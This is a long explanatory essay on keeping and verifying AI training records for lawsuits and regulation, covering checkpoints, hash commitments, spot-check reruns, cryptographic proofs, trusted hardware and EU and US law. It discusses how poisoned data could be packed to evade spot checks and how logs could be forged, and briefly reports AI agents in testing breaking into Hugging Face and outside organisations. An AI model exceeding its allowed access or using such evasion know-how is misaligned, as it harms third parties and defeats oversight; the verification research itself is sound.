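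Drift between reruns is a bigger problem for questions about one particular chatbot than for comparisons of several models, which already allow for random differences. An outsider can also check more easily that a record is genuine if the training run can be repeated exactly.

### Fingerprints for finding faults

A harmful behaviour may also come from an unintended fault that isn't in any dataset. Engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got an alert more than 3,000 steps into a training run on about a thousand chips. Experts spent five days rerunning it with different settings, without progress. The cause was a timing error in one small piece of code, which corrupted a few numbers when the text contained certain rare patterns.

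In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the tool ByteDance now uses for such cases. They consider full determinism too expensive for commercial training, so the tool saves only a small fingerprint of the numbers at selected points in the calculation. An engineer then compares a suspect run with a reference run and finds the first point where the fingerprints differ. In eight months the tool helped diagnose 20 faults and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. In a separate mode, it caught more than 21 cases in which hardware had silently produced wrong numbers.

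The engineers still had to repeat part of the training to make the comparison, so fingerprints don't replace checkpoints or the data order. But fingerprints are small, and a company under commercial pressure chose to record them for its own benefit. It is therefore more realistic to expect developers to record fingerprints routinely than to make their training runs fully repeatable.

### What open projects keep

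Several research groups already publish nearly everything in the first part of the list. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, and a tool that rebuilds the exact batch used at every step. Ten of those checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and most of the rest are 1,000 steps apart. The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can study later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks changes around step 1,000, so it excludes SmolLM3, another open model, whose checkpoints were 40,000 steps apart.

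The Pythia record also made a causal experiment practical. Starting from late checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the test the researchers had targeted. An investigator could use the same method to study a model's advice about mixing drugs, if the model learned that advice after the checkpoint.

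The record for *Olmo 3* includes the data, code, checkpoints and training logs for every stage, from pretraining to reward training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project, published a list of all its training datasets with their licences and reproducible versions. These projects show that such records are technically feasible, but not that companies would volunteer them, because none of the projects had to protect a trade secret or prepare for a lawsuit over its product.

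Full records can still be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left one Pythia model out of its results because the checkpoints might not match the published data order. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the main released version of one OLMo 2 model does not match the checkpoint it should. Outside researchers found both problems because the files were public. Similar errors in a company's private archive could go unnoticed until a witness relied on the records under oath.

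The SwaFlow developers built a check for this kind of error. For a given training step, their software converts the documents listed in the log into tokens again and compares the result with the tokens the training program received. With the published files, 170 sequences from eight points in training matched exactly. But the developers left out the state of the random-number generator, so a run resumed from one of the 386 published checkpoints draws different random noise from the original.

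Commercial developers publish much less. NVIDIA's *Stage 0* gives the pretraining configuration, base software version and 768-chip layout for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The instructions take part of the code from a named branch, which engineers can keep changing, so a lasting record should identify the exact version of that code. Donaghy and colleagues place the leading OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models in the most closed category, in which users cannot learn the design or training history. Companies can keep unpublished records, as ByteDance does, but outsiders mostly don't know how complete they are.

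### Tracing data to its source

The oldest part of a training record is often the weakest, because the developer depends on what earlier owners wrote down. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that error rates exceeded 50%. A developer that copied the licence field from such a site would have a record that looked complete but was often wrong, so it should save the original licence text as well.

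Websites also change their permissions. In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources. To show later that it had permission to collect a page, a developer needs a copy of the site's rules from the day of the crawl.

PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a way to connect these facts. It describes a history in terms of things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. In the warfarin case, the forum page and the cleaned text would be things, the filter run an activity, and the data team the responsible party. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, a tool that extracts this kind of history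 from experiment-tracking software that engineers already use. The paper also proposes a manifest that ties each training run to its sources, processing steps and licences. A standard makes records easier to search and compare, but it does not fill in facts that were never recorded.

### The hard cases

When another model wrote the training data, saving only the text is not enough, as Cloud and colleagues showed with number sequences. The developer should also record the name and exact version of that model, the instructions it received, and the rules for keeping or rejecting its output. This is easy for the developer's own models, but for a competitor's chatbot, the developer can record the name and date but can't trace the text any further.

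Work done by outside vendors can also leave gaps in the developer's records. A vendor may deliver 100,000 rated medical answers without saying who rated them, what instructions the raters had, or whether some raters pasted the questions into a chatbot. The developer can keep the delivered file and the instructions it sent. To get the other information, it would need a contract, signed before the work begins, that requires the vendor to keep its own records and open them to an investigation.

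Continual updates make it unclear what a record of "the model" should cover. A chatbot that advised the man in March may have changed several times by June. A single release can also combine several training runs. Ai2 carried out one stage of training for Olmo 3's larger model as two parallel runs and merged the results. The records therefore need to link every version to the versions it was made from. Deletion schedules should take these links into account, because a model still in use may have been trained from an old model's checkpoint.

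When AI agents run experiments, there is more to record, including decisions made by the agents. An agent might try 300 reward settings overnight, keep the one that scores best and delete the others. An investigator would want the agent's instructions, its model version, every command and all 300 results, in a log that the agent cannot edit. The agent's explanation of its choice is weaker evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in the choice. A person should approve any setting that goes into the final training run and record whether they examined the results or read only the agent's summary.

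## How could an outsider know that the training record is true and complete?

Suppose the developer in the warfarin case kept a full record of the training run and has given it to the man's expert. The expert needs to know whether anyone has altered the record since training, and whether it was originally accurate and complete. A developer can easily rule out later alterations with a cryptographic commitment. Showing that the record was accurate and complete is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it for a leading commercial model.

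### Locking the record

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

The developer could lock its record like this:

1. During training, it hashes every batch of data and every checkpoint.
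2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until only one code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root.
3. It deposits the root with someone independent, such as a regulator or a timestamping service, who records the date.
4. If a dispute arises, it reveals the relevant batch and the few hashes that connect it to the root.

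If a record has four batches with the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the developer hashes *a* with *b* to get *e*, and *c* with *d* to get *f*, then hashes *e* with *f* to get the root. To prove that the third batch was in the record, the developer shows the expert that batch along with *d* and *e*. The expert hashes the batch to get *c*, hashes *c* with *d* to get *f*, and hashes *e* with *f*. If the result matches the deposited root, the batch was in the record on the date of the deposit. For a run with 1.8 billion sequences of text, the proof for one sequence needs 31 extra hashes, about a kilobyte, and the other sequences stay secret.

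Kong and colleagues demonstrated a kind of forgery in which a developer swaps disputed examples out of its log. Depositing the log's root before the dispute would expose this, because the altered log would give a different root. But if the man sues in June and the developer deposits the root in July, the deposit proves only that nobody has changed the record since July.

A developer can hash a false log as easily as a true one. If it leaves out a batch, or lists a harmless batch in place of the real one, the hash tree will still look normal. It could also deposit roots for several versions of the record and later produce whichever version suits it best. The depository should therefore tie each deposit to a named training run and keep every deposit.

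### Rerunning parts of the training

To find out whether a log was true when the developer made it, someone has to compare it with the training it describes. In a *proof of learning*, the developer saves checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training in each from its first checkpoint on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because reruns rarely match exactly, the verifier accepts a small gap, measured against how far the weights moved during the segment. Researchers later found that forged records could pass such checks and take less computation to produce than honest training.

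*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines proof of learning with commitments. The trainer deposits a Merkle root after each pass through the data. The verifier then chooses which segments to rerun using a random number generated after the deposit, so the trainer can't know in advance which segments have to be genuine. The tests used tiny models, with at most 500,000 weights. In those tests, rerunning segments exposed fabricated runs filled with statistics copied from real training, which none of the statistical detectors tried could distinguish from honest runs.

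*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an earlier method called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer computes its random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, so changing a single character would reorder all the data. This stops a dishonest developer from choosing a convenient order afterwards. For a short time, a model retains recent training text unusually well, so the verifier can test 1% of the examples on nearby checkpoints to tell whether the model trained on the claimed data just before each checkpoint.

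These tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. On a model with 124 million weights, they detected two runs spliced together and data that the trainer claimed but had not used. They could not detect undisclosed extra data, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. Rerunning segments of the training can reveal additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't work for reward training, where the data does not exist in advance.

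### The arithmetic of spot checks

If a fraction *s* of the segments are false and a verifier reruns *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1 in 100,000 is false, the chance is about 0.3%.

If the $50 million training run from the storage estimates is divided into 100,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them costs about $150,000, which a court might accept in a large case. But if only one segment is false, an outsider would have to rerun 95,000 segments, at a cost of $47.5 million, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

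One false segment can hide something important. Each segment would contain about 150,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, and Souly and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with about 250 documents, which would be less than 0.2% of the segment's text. Even if the verifier happened to rerun that segment, the result might be close enough to the recorded checkpoint to pass, unless the developer had made the training exactly repeatable.

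Random checks are much better at finding honest mistakes, which tend to affect many segments at once. If a software error recorded the wrong data order in 30% of the segments, ten random checks would have a 97% chance of finding it. An investigator with a specific suspicion can choose which segments to check. For example, if the chatbot's advice about painkillers worsened sharply between two checkpoints, the investigator can rerun the training between them.

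### Training Witnesses

Checking segments after training requires the developer to store large checkpoints. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of this storage by checking the run while it happens. A logging program runs beside the training software and writes an entry for every update of the weights. Each entry contains hashes of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. It also contains a signature and a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can later insert or remove an entry unnoticed. After logging each update, the program randomly chooses whether to repeat it on the declared data. It repeats about 1% of updates, and the check fails if the results differ.

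To fingerprint the weights, the program combines them in a fixed set of random ways and records the results. Anyone with the finished model can repeat the calculation and check the result against the log. Training on undeclared data slightly shifts many weights, so it normally changes the fingerprint. If the developer secretly trained the model between two logged updates, the fingerprint after the first update would not match the fingerprint before the second.

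The method also supports negative answers, which earlier statistical tests mostly could not. The log includes a fingerprint of every run of tokens of a fixed length in the training data. To check whether the model trained on the warfarin thread, a verifier can fingerprint the thread the same way and look for a match. If there is none, the thread was not in the declared data, and the random checks are evidence that the model trained on nothing else. This is far stronger evidence than a failed search of whatever files the company still has. But the check detects only identical runs of tokens, so the model could still have trained on a translation or paraphrase of the thread.

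In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the logging added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use in the main comparison, which used two chips. If the $50 million run slowed by the same 19%, it would cost an extra $9.5 million, which is a lot for a developer to spend on a record that mainly benefits others.

Liu and Sharma report almost certain detection of any amount of false data large enough to poison a model. Their tests spread the false data evenly through training, which makes it easier to catch. If the program repeats 1% of updates, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one false update when 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 updates. If the developer packed the same documents into five updates, the chance would be 5%. Packing them so tightly might make the poison less effective, but a court couldn't assume that.

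The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The developer can't tamper with the logging program.** The program runs on the developer's own machines and relies on scrambled code to hide its secret keys. Liu and Sharma did not carry out a full security audit. They had an AI agent try to produce a false certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. A company facing billions of dollars in damages could try much harder.
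- **Cheating changes the fingerprint.** The mathematical guarantee is weak against someone who alters a small set of carefully chosen weights in a way the fingerprint misses. Liu and Sharma tried to attack a 100-million-weight model like this, and could not change its output meaningfully without detection. That is encouraging, but it is experimental evidence and not a proof.
- **The verifier has the starting weights and the finished model.** A company that keeps its weights secret would have to show them to someone it trusts.

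The developer also has to use the method from the start of training, because nobody can produce such a log for a chatbot that has already been trained.

### Mathematical proofs and trusted chips

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that it carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing the private data used. The developer commits to the data and weights, then produces a proof that anyone can check in seconds. The verifier doesn't have to choose samples or trust a program on the developer's computer.

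The obstacle is the cost of producing the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that have proved fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. In those tests, training changed only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, and not the original weights. Even so, proving one step took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the whole $50 million run would cost $50 billion.

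Proofs covering an update to all the weights have worked only on far smaller networks. *zkDL* (2023) handled one with about 10 million weights, taking less than a second per update, according to Liu and Sharma. Another problem, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, is that these proofs hide the data but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

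Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving a language model's full training too computationally demanding to be practical, so they prove the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how the committed model scored. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations for a 512-token test took 131 seconds. A regulator could use this to confirm that the chatbot it tested is the one the developer committed to, and that nobody adjusted it after seeing the questions. The score would not show what data the model was trained on.

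*Trusted hardware* is much faster. A processor with this feature isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the owner's software, and signs a statement identifying the program that ran. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current systems extend this protection to graphics chips and encrypt the links between them. An outsider checks signed statements from both the processor and the graphics chips.

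Akgül and colleagues argue that trusted hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a developer used. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by having the protected program hash each training record while reading it. The hashes combine into one code that doesn't depend on the order of the records, so the dataset can stay on an ordinary disk and the program can sample from it at random. This added less than 11% overhead to common operations. The signed statement still can't show where the records came from or what an earlier filter removed.

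The table compares what researchers have managed with each approach.

| Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of an update to all weights | About 10 million weights | Under a second per update in *zkDL* |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a finished model's score | 13 billion | About two minutes per short test |
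| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| Trusted hardware running a finished model | 70 billion | Almost none |

The figure for trusted hardware, from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is for answering questions, not for training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train today's large models entirely inside trusted hardware, because memory is limited and support varies across types of chips. They suggest training at full speed on ordinary chips while committing to the intermediate results. A trusted processor later reruns random blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps, and releases only the verdict. An outsider can then check a secret model without seeing its weights, though the spot-check arithmetic still applies.

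Anyone relying on trusted hardware must also trust the chip maker, and perhaps whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers have made this hardware faster by giving up resistance to physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude such attacks from their security claims. This is a serious weakness if the developer under investigation owns the data centre. A signed statement is more convincing if the developer rents its chips from a cloud company with no stake in the case.

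### Training that the record leaves out

A complete and accurate record of one training run can still mislead. The chatbot's record won't contain the warfarin thread if its content reached the chatbot only through text written by an older model. The developer could also start the recorded run from weights it had already trained on the thread. Choi and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a dishonest developer could present the finished model as the starting point.

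Training Witnesses doesn't solve this problem, because its log begins with the starting weights. A verifier would need a chain of records. Every run would have to start either from random weights generated from a published seed or from the final weights of another committed run. Each piece of model-written text would have to point to the record of the model that wrote it.

Showing that there was no secret run is harder, because it means accounting for everything the developer's chips did. Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would have to match every copy to a declared run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden stock of them.

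The spot-check formula applies here too. If a company had 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret run, inspecting 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, assuming the chips still held the saved copies. If the company used only eight chips, the chance would be about 2%. Shavit designed the scheme for very large runs and acknowledges that it doesn't cover small ones, such as further training an existing model. A developer may need only a few chips to train a finished chatbot on some bad medical advice.

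For a lawsuit, ordinary business records may be more useful. The software that assigns jobs to chips usually keeps a log, and cloud providers send itemised bills. An auditor can compare these with the developer's list of training runs and ask about any job that isn't on it. A company could hide a run by disguising it as routine testing, but it would have to falsify several sets of records that different people keep.

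### Experts, auditors and employees

In practice, the developer will probably have to trust someone with its secrets. This is also much more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof, which would keep them hidden. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which a trusted third party repeats the training, and reports that it was about 220 times more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof for a small image model.

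In a US lawsuit, the outsider could be an expert appointed by the judge under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and both sides can question the expert. A developer therefore can't withhold an unfavourable result, as it might if it had commissioned the study itself. The judge can also order the company to give the expert access to the weights, logs and chips needed to rerun segments of training. Judges rarely appoint their own experts, though, and an expert who arrives years after training can examine only what the company kept.

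An outside auditor can start earlier. It could receive commitments during training, choose segments to rerun while the checkpoints still exist, and interview engineers before they forget or leave. But the developer usually chooses the auditor and decides what it may see and publish. An auditor who depends on the company for future access also has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic's agreement to let METR investigate its cybersecurity incidents is a useful precedent, but a company can refuse such an agreement unless the law requires one.

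A developer could also let an outside body hold the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data, license it to developers and check that they used nothing else. The developer could no longer lose or edit the only copy, but the trust would still have to detect undeclared data.

AI systems may eventually do some of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system that would read secret records and release only a conclusion that reveals nothing sensitive. The paper estimated in June 2025 that such a system was one to four years away. Both sides would have to trust the system, and it would have to resist manipulation by text planted in the records.

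Sworn testimony can reveal facts that were never logged. The man's lawyers can ask an engineer whether anyone trained another version of the chatbot, whether the team left any runs out of the record, and who had permission to change it. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives the answers some weight. But a witness may not know the answer. In the OpenAI litigation, the company's witness could not say how often the company had run a procedure. Engineers who did the work are likely to answer such questions better than someone the company has briefed to speak for it.

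A whistleblower may be the only person willing to reveal that a training run is missing from the record. A large secret run would take several people to set up, and any of them might report it if the law protected them from being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Investigators can't count on this, since the people involved may be loyal, frightened or unaware that anything was wrong. A whistleblower can also be mistaken or have seen only part of what happened.

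A tip is especially useful if the developer has already locked its records. Suppose an engineer reports that someone added undeclared medical data just after training restarted from a particular crash. That narrows the search to ten of the 100,000 segments. A random check of 300 segments would probably miss all ten, but the investigator can rerun those ten for about $5,000, using data and checkpoints the developer committed to before anyone complained.

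## What records does the law already require developers to keep?

By December 2026, both the EU and California required AI developers to document how they had trained their models. These laws mostly require descriptions, though, and a developer can write an accurate description and then delete the data and checkpoints that an investigator would need to rerun a suspect stretch of training.

### The EU's file on each model

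The EU's AI Act has the most extensive record-keeping requirements. Its rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers have had to comply for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 for older ones. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

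The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force days before that. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed parts of the Act but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. The current text, printed in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a developer to write technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to keep it up to date.

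*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents. The developer must describe the type and origin of its data, how it obtained, selected and filtered it, and how many data points it used. It must also give its key design choices, the reasons for them, and what it designed the model to optimise for. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the $50 million run in the earlier cost estimates would qualify.

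That seems like a good start on the warfarin case, but the documentation can be very short. Many developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a documentation form. The form recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on how and why the developer made its key design choices. For the origin of the data, it offers boxes to tick, such as "web crawling" and "user data". A note recording that someone raised the weight on the reassurance reward because users disliked cautious medical answers takes about 15 words, so 200 words would hold 13 such notes. A large training run involves far more decisions than that, so the developer might well leave this one out.

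The form does ask for one thing an investigator would value, which is evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, where one is available. The man's expert could use that hash to confirm that the developer had handed over the right finished model, but not to find out how the developer trained it.

Companies that sign the code promise to keep old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market. They also promise to protect it from "unintended alterations", though an investigator would worry more about intended ones. The AI Office and national authorities may see the documentation only on request, and only the items they strictly need. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version, without the account of the training process or the reasons for design choices, and the public gets neither version. But once the documentation exists, the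 injured man's lawyers can ask for it in discovery, so it may be more useful in a US court than intended.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless their models carry systemic risk.

The code's separate safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories keep their evaluation results and descriptions of their safety measures for at least 10 years. After a serious incident, which can include serious harm to one person's health, they must also send the AI Office a report that includes a root-cause analysis. This requirement is the closest that current law or official codes come to a duty to answer a causal question. The analysis must cover the outputs that led to the harm and the factors behind them, including the user's input and any safeguards that failed. A developer could complete it from the conversation log and a few tests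 on the finished model, without examining the training run.

### The public summary, and why it can't settle membership

Every developer of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must also publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what goes in it. The summary covers every stage of training, but in little detail:

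| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and the type of media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own web crawling | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
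| Users' data | Which of its services the data came from |
| Text written by other models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

If the man's lawyers find the warfarin forum's domain listed in this summary, they will know that the developer trained on something from the forum, but not necessarily on this thread. If the developer filtered as heavily as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, it may have removed most of the forum's pages before training.

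A missing domain proves even less. The forum may be among the 90% of domains that the developer doesn't have to list. The thread may have come from Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, so the developer names the dataset but not the websites in it. A developer that relied entirely on Common Crawl for its web pages would not have to list any domains. Or a data vendor may have supplied the thread as part of a bundle, which the developer can describe in general terms.

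Size thresholds also let developers leave out a good deal of detail. A public dataset counts as "large" only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave out the name of a dataset of 290 billion tokens, or roughly 290 million documents. Developers report the total size of the text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is anything over 10 trillion tokens.

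The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It reads the word "summary" in the Act as ruling out a list of individual works, and the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. For domains that are not on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used protected content from a given site. This would help establish whether a particular work was in the training data, but it is voluntary. For models released before August 2025, a developer may leave gaps if it can't find the information or if retrieving it would be disproportionately difficult, provided it says so and explains why.

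Developers have published less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries as enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. Each version is a different collection of pages, so a reader can't check whether the forum was included. The group mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades are one group's judgment, but anyone can confirm that the summaries don't list the domains.

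### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has much stronger tools than the public does. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined as much as $600 million, which is a stronger reason to prepare a careful answer than the extra half-day of testimony that followed OpenAI's poor deposition.

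If the answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows that access to extend to the model's weights, the machines that host it and everything the company's employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

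An evaluator with that access could run every test on a finished model that a claimant would need a court order to run. The regulation's list of what evaluators can access doesn't mention the training corpus or old checkpoints, although the AI Office could presumably request them as further information. But a developer that deleted its checkpoints a month after training would have broken none of these rules, and could truthfully reply that it has no checkpoints to provide.

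Article 93 of the Act also lets the European Commission act on the AI Office's findings by requiring a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission presents these powers as a fallback if informal talks with a company fail. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in the EU's courts.

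So far the European Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that developers of systemic-risk models got additional ones. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and that the Commission had approached developers that had published no training summary. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and only then risks a fine for not replying. The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

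According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), by October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents that summer. During testing, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

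Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If that exempts models still being tested, the AI Office may have no right to the records a safety investigator would most want. It is at least plausible that the Act does apply, since it calls for developers to assess the risks of models that they have to test before release, and the Commission evidently thinks it has the power to ask for such records.

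### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act also has a logging rule, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. These systems must automatically record events while they operate. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and technical documentation, including a description of the training data, for 10 years.

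None of this applies yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved the start date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards were ready.

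Once the rule applies, the logs will help establish what a system did on a given day, and perhaps which version was running, but they won't show how the developer trained it. The man's chatbot probably wouldn't be covered anyway, unless its developer marketed it for medical use. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a lawsuit, because an injured person may take longer to find a lawyer.

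### California and New York

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites since 1 January 2026. The description is a "high-level summary" that must address twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data. The law sets no period for keeping the underlying data or the records behind the summary.

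In their first training data disclosures under the California statute, OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without detailing individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The statute's "high-level" wording seems to encourage such broad descriptions.

xAI sued to block California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law took its property and forced it to speak. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed to the Ninth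 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Outside groups were still filing briefs in late July, when Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defended the law. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling before the end of the year.

If xAI wins on trade secrets, the ruling could affect record-keeping less than it seems, because the lawsuit is about what a company must publish. Companies would have a different and probably weaker objection to a law that made them keep detailed records and show them only to a regulator or a court.

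SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks and barely covers training data. A large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days to the state's emergency office, which can keep the report confidential. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law's only notable retention rule applies to documents the developer writes for publication. If it redacts part of one, it must keep the full version for five years.

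SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model in the earlier cost estimates took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the law would not cover it, although it would count as a systemic risk in Europe. A single case of bleeding after bad drug advice would also be far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

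New York nearly required developers to keep more useful records. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and seem to have removed this requirement. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

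In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to draft legislation to override those laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, because that takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. A weak national standard could require developers to record less than they do now, although a strong one would be better than two sets of state rules with different reporting deadlines.

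### The FTC's demands and its deletion orders

No general federal law requires AI developers to keep training records, so the Federal Trade Commission has to rely on whatever records they have. Its October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered safeguards, privacy policies and safety incidents, and were part of an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported. The agency also wants to question Anthropic executives, and the company warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Curi.

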